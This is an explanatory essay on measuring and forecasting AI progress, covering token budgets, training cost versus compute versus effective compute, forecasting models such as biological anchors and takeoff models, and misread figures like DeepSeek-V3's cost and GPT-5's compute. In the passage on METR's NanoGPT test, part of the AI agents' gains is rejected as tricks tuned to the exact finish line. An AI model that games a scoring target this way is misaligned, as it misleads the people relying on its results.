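*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the same models with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. On a test of mathematics and academic knowledge, raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22%. The models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's own hacking tasks, and up to 50 million for some.

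Longer tasks need larger token budgets. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the smallest number of tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model's time horizon look shorter than it is.

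For the hacking tasks, AISI estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. This length, or time horizon, was about 2 hours for the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. Two evaluators using these different budgets could therefore disagree by more than a year about how advanced the same model is.

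For models released over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI estimated them at the larger token budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

An estimate of algorithmic efficiency that compares models by their scores needs to fix the token budget as well as the test. If two models are trained with the same FLOP but one uses ten times as many tokens to reach a higher score, a formula that includes only training compute attributes the whole difference to better algorithms. The roughly 10× gain from the first reasoning models needs the same caution, because each answer also cost far more to produce.

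Tokens used at run time can't be converted into training FLOP at a fixed rate, because the benefit of extra tokens depends on the task. AISI found the largest gains from extra tokens where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack on a computer system. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

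## How forecasts differ when the measure changes

Suppose a forecaster expects a new ability to arrive once the largest training run is 1,000 times bigger than today's. At current growth rates, that takes 5.5 years if size is measured in dollars and 4.3 years if it is measured in FLOP. In effective compute, it takes 2.6 years if algorithms improve 3× a year and 2.0 years if they improve 6×. The table counts from December 2026 and starts from a run costing $400 million, about the highest cost in Epoch AI's data as of mid-2026.

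| Measure | Growth per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Date reached | Cost of the largest run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 3.5× | 5.5 years | Mid-2032 | $400 billion |
| Training compute | 5× | 4.3 years | Spring 2031 | $86 billion |
| Effective compute, algorithms improving 3× | 15× | 2.6 years | Mid-2029 | $10 billion |
| Effective compute, algorithms improving 6× | 30× | 2.0 years | Late 2028 | $5 billion |

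A $400 billion run would cost about 0.3% of world output, and investors may never pay for one. But a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute requires a run costing only $5 billion to $10 billion, because cheaper chips and better algorithms supply the rest of the increase.

The forecast dates also depend on the trend chosen for each measure. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, multiplies spending growth of 2.6× a year by growth in FLOP per dollar of 1.35×. The result is FLOP growth of only 3.5× a year, at which a 1,000-fold rise takes 5.5 years. Redwood expects developers to stop lengthening their training runs, because a long run misses whatever researchers invent while it is under way. But it also estimates algorithmic progress at 4.5× a year, so effective compute grows 16× a year, almost the same as in the table.

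The measures diverge even more if spending stops growing. Suppose developers hold the budget for their largest run flat for three years:

- In dollars, the run stays the same size.
- In FLOP, it grows 1.49^3 = 3.3×, because chips keep getting cheaper.
- In effective compute, it grows about 90× if algorithms improve 3× a year, and about 700× if they improve 6×.

A 90-fold rise is more than the 68-fold increase in FLOP from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the rise would be far smaller if efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months for runs of fixed size. At that rate, three years of flat spending would raise effective compute only about 23-fold.

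### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on these growth rates is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. She had no direct way to know, so she took several biological quantities as guides and weighted them. One was the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Others started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The median requirement was about 10^35 FLOP, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

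Cotra then projected three paths separately: spending on the largest run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic progress. Spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 and keep doubling until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output. The model treated better algorithms as reducing the compute required, which is equivalent to increasing effective compute. It gave a 46% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's own median was 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

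Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but that her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too slow. She assumed about 1.3× a year, while the measured rate was 3×.

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. She lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. AlexNet's accuracy was also an easy target, and measured progress tends to be slower on easy targets. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecasting model.

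A rough calculation with Cotra's numbers illustrates how much this one input matters. Her 2020 inputs imply a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. From 2025, the calculation extends her growth rates until effective compute, measured against 2020 algorithms, reaches the required 10^35 FLOP. It ignores the spread around that requirement and the cap on spending.

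| Growth rates used | Year effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates for all three paths | 2047 |
| Algorithmic progress changed to 3× a year from 2020 | 2033 |
| FLOP growth changed to 5× a year from 2025 | 2035 |
| Both changed | 2030 |

Algorithmic progress moves the forecast date most, by 14 years, but growth in FLOP moves it by 12. So it is a little generous to say that Cotra's spending path was close. Her estimate of 2025 spending was good, but she expected spending to double only every two and a half years after that.

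Faster growth also makes the biological part of the model less important. A requirement ten times higher delays the forecast date by almost three years at Cotra's growth rates, but by ten months at 15× a year. This helps explain why critics' long arguments over the anchors mattered so little.

An Astral Codex Ten essay says that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, when it actually grew 10.7×. The error was probably larger, because Cotra's long-run rates multiply to only about 2.3× and Davidson's original settings to about 2.5×. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single fixed values for such inputs instead of distributions. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given more weight to early dates. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as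 those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### How the 2022 tournament compares

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some questions matched the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's inputs and runs the model with the superforecasters' median answers.

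| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by end of 2024 | About $350 million for GPT-4.5, early 2025 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, raised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 | 4.5 × 10^17 to 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Halving time of the price of a FLOP | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
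| Halving time of the FLOP needed for fixed performance | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

The doubling and halving times from Cotra and the XPT are averages over decades, whereas the later estimates cover a few recent years of trends that will probably slow. The cost of the largest run is the fairest comparison. The superforecasters' $35 million was about a tenth of the central rental estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-4, released less than five months after the tournament closed, had already cost $40 million by the amortised method. Cotra's $1 billion was about three times the central estimate for GPT-4.5, though within its range of $130 million to $1.2 billion.

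For FLOP per dollar, which forecast looks more accurate depends on how costs and usage are counted. Hadshar judged in 2023 that the forecasts from Cotra and the XPT superforecasters were both already too low, and that Cotra's would prove more accurate. An H100 bought for $26,000 and run at its advertised peak speed for three years delivers 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's revised figure. Renting a similar chip for $2 an hour at 25% utilisation yields 4.5 × 10^17, below the superforecasters' figure. The two forecasts also covered slightly different quantities, because the XPT question concerned retail chip prices, while Cotra estimated what a large company would pay.

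With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 20% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, and a median of about 2090. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending accounted for more of the difference from Cotra's own forecast than any other input. Algorithmic progress does not explain the difference, because the superforecasters expected it to be faster than Cotra did, though only for image classification.

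The participants did not necessarily believe the model. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model gave 35% using their own inputs. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow more than 15% in a single year.

The tournament's forecasts about AI itself were poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

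Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This is only modest support for extrapolation in general, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such an algorithm. For the scale of training, though, extending the recent trend would have been much more accurate than the superforecasters' prediction that spending would double every 8.4 years.

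### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, the Direct Approach, bases its compute requirement on a scaling law for language models instead of on the brain. In this model, an AI counts as transformative once it can write something as long as a scientific paper that a human judge cannot reliably distinguish from an expert's work.

Pretraining loss provides the link to compute. The more a model's predictions differ from real text, the fewer tokens a perfect judge needs to detect the difference. For its text to pass as human for twice as long, a model has to halve the removable part of its loss, which takes about 100 times as much compute. Human judges need more tokens than a perfect judge. Epoch AI assumes about 53 times as many, which lowers the compute requirement.

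On the supply side, the model projects physical FLOP and then effective FLOP. In the model, transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective FLOP exceeds the requirement. Over many runs with inputs drawn from ranges, the model gave a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI described these results as a simple extrapolation and said they did not represent its overall view.

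The forecast date depends most on how long the AI's text has to pass as human. Epoch AI's 80% range for that length, from an internal poll, is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, or nearly seven doublings. Each doubling would multiply the compute required by 100, but the model treats its estimate as an upper limit and shrinks distances above 10^25 FLOP, which reduces that factor to about 27. At 15× a year, effective compute takes 1.2 years to grow 27-fold, so the whole range spans about eight years. Uncertainty about how much slower human judges are adds several more years. Epoch AI called that slowdown "perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters".

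Spending growth is better measured, yet Epoch AI changed its estimate within a few months. The first version assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year, based on the largest training runs. In October 2023, Epoch AI switched to a trend for all significant runs, which gave 146% to 246% a year. After five years, growth at the midpoints of these two ranges leads to spending levels that differ by a factor of 20. Both ranges came from the same research group's data on training costs, so the choice of which models to include in a trend can shift a forecast by years.

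### Davidson's takeoff model and its successors

Cotra and Epoch AI both projected their inputs without modeling how AI itself would change them. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models this effect. In his model, as AI becomes able to do more of the economy's work, investors spend more on it, and AI also does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

Davidson studied the length of AI takeoff, the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. The choice of measure therefore changes the forecast length of the takeoff as well as its date. Without help from AI, the takeoff lasts ten years if effective compute grows 2.5× a year, as in Davidson's original settings. It lasts 3.4 years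 at 15× and 2.7 years at 30×. A forecaster who mistakenly applied the 5× trend in FLOP would get 5.7 years.

Forecasts of effective compute include a parameter for the returns to research, which Davidson set at 1.25. At that value, each doubling of research input multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. For efficiency to triple each year, research input has to grow 2.4× a year. When AI does much of the research, this input can grow much faster than the number of human researchers, and effective compute jumps.

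Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy around 2040, or 2043 in Astral Codex Ten's account. In 2025, John Crox reviewed the model with newer data and arrived at about 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moves the original date to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, both measured with 2022 algorithms, moves it to 2032 even at the old growth rates. The lower requirement rests on a judgement that AI models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The date depends more on that share, which is hard to check, than on any growth rate.

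This way of forecasting predates Cotra by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces it to Hans Moravec, who compared the processing speed of computers with that of the human brain. In 1988 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

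The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also models how AI speeds up AI research, but ties effective compute to METR's time horizon instead of the brain. The date of its first major milestone, the automation of coding at an AI company, depends heavily on the horizon required. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's guess that serious self-improvement starts at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. The difference between three weeks and three months is just over two doublings, or about 15 months if horizons double every seven months. That range is much narrower than the one the brain anchors gave, partly because researchers can already measure the horizons of AI models.

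### A slowdown in compute

The multiplication behind effective compute treats growth in FLOP and algorithmic progress as separate. If algorithms improve only because researchers run more experiments, a slowdown in compute lowers both. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this case from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once growth has settled down, the equation implies that algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute, on a logarithmic scale. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research and development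 (R&D) compute, then:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 for OpenAI, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If R&D compute grows 4× a year, horizons double about every seven months, close to what METR measured from 2019 to 2025. If it grows 2× a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, they double about every 14 months.

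To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars to FLOP with the cost methods of Cottier and colleagues. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute after 2030 would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

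AI with a one-month time horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed most because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each trained at several sizes with the same methods. Under the theory, a given percentage increase in compute raises horizon by the same percentage at any scale. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the two families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each run balanced parameters and text. But the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Two model families are too few to settle which version is right.

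Limits on chips and money could bring such a slowdown. Redwood Research expects one around 2029. It estimated in May 2025 that AI chips already took about 15% of advanced chip-making capacity, which leaves fewer than three doublings before manufacturers have to build new factories. It also expects slower growth in compute to take perhaps two or three years to slow AI progress, whereas the model by Whitfill and colleagues has no lag. Adding a lag would shorten the delays to milestones around 2030.

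The model starts by assuming that horizons have grown at a constant rate, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that growth in METR's horizon sped up when reasoning models appeared. Progress also sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without tools, showed no acceleration.

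The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the break may not extend to other work. For software tasks, though, the break means that something other than R&D compute has raised horizons. A forecast that ties horizons to compute in fixed proportion therefore probably overstates the effect of a slowdown in compute growth.

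### AI-run research without extra compute

The slowdown model's most consequential assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

They also tested a version in which researchers' labour contributes. With labour counting for 67% of research input and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation covers only human staff. In the same equation, research labour growing about 7× a year would fully offset a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year. Hiring people cannot increase labour that fast, but AI agents could if they can do researchers' work and become cheaper to run each year.

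Whether the process could sustain itself depends on the returns to research, which Anson Ho defines in an essay for Epoch AI as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that better algorithms let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With returns of 1.25, the doubled effort raises efficiency 2.4×, which lets the company run even more researchers, and each round's gain is larger than the last. With returns of 0.8, the first round raises efficiency 1.7×, the second 1.6×, and the gains keep shrinking. Published estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1.

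Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. They assume algorithmic progress of 3× a year, while he favours 10×, which would raise the returns several-fold. But they also attribute to research effort some gains that may have come from larger training runs, because some inventions pay off only at scale, and correcting this would lower the returns. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. If researchers can find out what works only by running big experiments, a lack of computing power would soon limit a company with a million AI researchers and no new chips.

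The figures for OpenAI lead to the same conclusion. If experiment compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the return of 0.95 must be multiplied by labour's 67% share, which gives about 0.64. Even Davidson's 1.25 would fall to 0.84. Both are below 1, so the feedback would fade. This assumes that labour's share never changes, but researchers who are much better at choosing experiments might need far fewer of them.

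Those who expect rapid acceleration can reasonably reply that better training text and better reinforcement learning tasks have driven much recent progress, and that AI systems might be able to produce both without larger training runs. Ho accepts this possibility but still leans against an explosion, giving about a 15% chance that efficiency improves 100,000-fold within a year.

Surveyed forecasters also doubted that growth in effective compute would speed up this much. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If three times as fast means three years of growth in one, 15× a year would become about 3,400×. Both groups thought that post-training was the part most likely to accelerate and that physical compute was unlikely to. When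 told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while experts barely changed theirs.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Much of this disagreement concerns how much research progress a dollar buys when it is spent on AI work and the experiments involved. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure of this called the expenditure horizon. Researchers give an AI agent a problem with a numerical score, such as making a training program faster, and record how the score improves as the agent spends money. They compare this with the improvement that human experts would get for the same money. Agents usually do better at first and then run out of ideas. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which humans catch up.

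A time horizon records only success or failure and doesn't set how much the model may spend on tokens or computing. The expenditure horizon sets one dollar budget for tokens and computing together. It also counts partial progress, so researchers can tell models apart with fewer trials.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models work on a recent record, with budgets of up to $10,000 each.

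GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting, so their horizons were $0. The highest were $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which made training 1% faster, and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made it 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's would be worth adopting, and rejected the rest mainly as tricks tuned to the exact finishing line. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000, so the models' unaided contribution was small, though developers have released stronger models since.

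The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% gain is assumed to cost humans. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. Both leading models had access to 32 chips throughout, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used the chips wastefully, but that cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much because the agents ran out of good ideas first. The test also left out people working with AI, which may speed up research more than agents working alone.

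The cost of each further 1% improvement stayed about the same while human contestants halved the training time, which suggests that ideas were not getting harder to find over that range. If this held generally, β in the slowdown model would be close to zero and the returns to research would be very high. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The result also applies only to a model that trains in under two minutes, where testing an idea costs very little, while testing one for frontier pretraining can cost millions of dollars.

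## Errors from reading one measure as another

Forecasters, journalists and investors have often treated a figure for one measure as evidence about another. The largest error, roughly 50,000-fold, came from extending a trend in FLOP without considering what the training runs would cost.

### The 3.4-month trend without its price

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. It thought the trend might well continue for some time because those runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware.

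FLOP that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5× a year. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, the hardware for the largest run costs 8.2 times as much each year. At that rate, its cost would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in under six years, so by early 2024 a single run would have needed the world's whole hardware budget.

Ryan Carey did a similar calculation within weeks of OpenAI's post. He found that the cost of the largest experiments would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated that the trend would make the largest run cost more than US GDP by about 2026.

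The table extends the 3.4-month doubling trend from AlphaGo Zero, starting at the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP implied by OpenAI's figures, and compares the projections with Epoch AI's estimates for later models.

| Model | Compute on the 2018 trend | Estimated compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 250× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3,800× |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^26 | 48,000× |

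At 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run that the trend implied for July 2025 would have cost about $53 trillion.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but a lack of money doesn't seem to have stopped it. Growth slowed around 2018, when the largest runs still cost a few million dollars and companies such as Google could have paid for several more doublings. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to the time needed to build large dedicated clusters.

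Compute growth of 11.5× a year was unaffordable, but it would also be a mistake to read these analyses as showing that growth was nearly over. Lohn and Musser argued that the next decade of AI could not rely only on more computing power. Since 2020, the compute of frontier language models has still grown about 5× a year, which has been affordable. As of mid-2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data had cost only about $400 million.

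### Algorithms compared with cheaper chips

Hernandez and Brown found that a 2019 model could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. They said Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period, and concluded that algorithms had yielded larger gains than hardware efficiency in areas of heavy investment. This is a fair comparison of two kinds of efficiency, but it is easily misread as the broader claim that algorithms contributed more than hardware to AI's progress between 2012 and 2020.

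The broader claim treats the fall in the price of a FLOP as if it were the growth in the number of FLOP used. Developers got more computing for each dollar, but they also spent far more dollars. Training compute rose about 660,000-fold from AlexNet to GPT-3, and cheaper chips account for only a factor of 11. The remaining factor of 60,000 came mostly from larger budgets, which is plausible because AlexNet's training took under a week on two gaming graphics cards.

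| Source of growth, 2012 to 2020 | Factor | Share of growth on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 11× | 14% |
| Spending and other growth in FLOP | 60,000× | 64% |
| Better algorithms | 44× | 22% |
| Effective compute | 29 million× | 100% |

The shares are rough because the table combines an efficiency gain from image recognition with the compute of a language model. But the conclusion would hold even if algorithms had improved 3× a year for eight years, a gain of about 6,600× instead of 44×, because they would still account for only 40% of the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found a nearly even split between algorithms and compute for image classifiers alone.

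A freeze in budgets would have removed almost two thirds of the growth. A forecaster who ranked the causes by 44 and 11 would have expected it to do little harm, because the stronger of the two causes would have continued. The same mistake is possible with current figures, because algorithmic progress of 3× a year is much faster than the 1.49× improvement in chip price-performance but slower than the 5× growth in FLOP.

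### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the company's technical report, this cost covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

The figure became famous a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Many people took $5.6 million as the cost of creating a model that rivalled the best American ones, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on chips and data centres. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in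 US history. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but the coverage centred on the fear that AI would need far fewer chips.

Pricing V3 on a wider basis gives much larger numbers.

| What the figure covers | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 | $5.6 million |
| R&D compute, if the final run had the same share as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax | 9.6% to 22.6% of the total | $25 million to $58 million |
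| Purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster | $56,500 per chip, as for GPT-4.5 | $116 million |

The second row is a guess, because DeepSeek has not published its research spending and may have spent more on experiments, relative to its final run, than those companies did. Post-training does not account for the gap either, because DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

Some of the corrections went too far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate is evidence that DeepSeek was not a small operation. But the servers also ran experiments, served customers and supported the hedge fund's trading, so comparing $1.6 billion with the cost of an American company's final training run would repeat the original error in reverse.

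A fair comparison is between final training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI used this figure in its own estimates. If that means $20 million to $40 million, DeepSeek-V3's final run was four to seven times cheaper. Amodei also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model trained roughly a year after Sonnet should have cost $5 million to $10 million. He had an interest in playing down a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, but on his numbers V3 was a good result that fitted the existing trend.

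Even a correct reading of V3's cost would not have shown that demand for chips was about to fall, because companies often respond to cheaper training by training more. By July 2025, Nvidia had recovered its losses and become the first company worth $4 trillion.

### GPT-5 and the supposed stall

Before GPT-5, each new numbered GPT model took roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used roughly 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about half as much as GPT-4.5, which had come out about five months earlier. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's training compute.

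Headlines declared that scaling was dead. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some people began to expect advanced AI later, and a few spoke of the end of pretraining. The writer had also expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but argued that a disappointing release was not evidence that progress had stalled.

Capability measurements support that view. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which took about five times as much compute. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released in April. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before.

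Ordinary algorithmic progress could offset much of the drop in FLOP. If efficiency improves 6× a year, it doubles in 4.6 months, about the time between the two releases. At 3× a year, doubling takes 7.6 months. Halving the compute should therefore have left GPT-5 roughly level with GPT-4.5 or slightly behind it, before counting any unusual gains from post-training.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that used $200 million of pretraining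 and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million and $2 million, a total about nine times lower. Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough because the data were limited and the saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the experiment compute and enough good training tasks, and faced pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

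GPT-4.5 did not show that pretraining had stopped working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated the return on pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, so its methods could be assumed to have barely changed. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored at least as well as this estimate predicted. Pretraining still gave a good return on compute, though reinforcement learning offered a better one.

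Internal test results that Anthropic published in December 2026 are another example of this error. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 scored 137 with a clearly lower loss than either, so a forecaster who looked only at pretraining loss would have ranked it above o1.

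Looking at spending would also have prevented the mistake. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less.

The largest models and the best models had been diverging before GPT-5 came out. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. The trend for the largest runs, 5× growth a year, would have given 56 times as much. Forecasters who relied on that trend therefore overestimated the FLOP used to train the best models, although the capability they had forecast did arrive.

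Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total for long. It predicted that GPT-6 would take more FLOP than GPT-4.5, but no one outside OpenAI knows whether it did. Loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that OpenAI did resume improving its pretrained models.

### Claude's test scores and prices

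Anthropic had never published the training compute of its models, so outsiders estimated it. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied partly on Anthropic's remarks that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, but labelled that figure speculative because it was based on the model's size relative to earlier ones.

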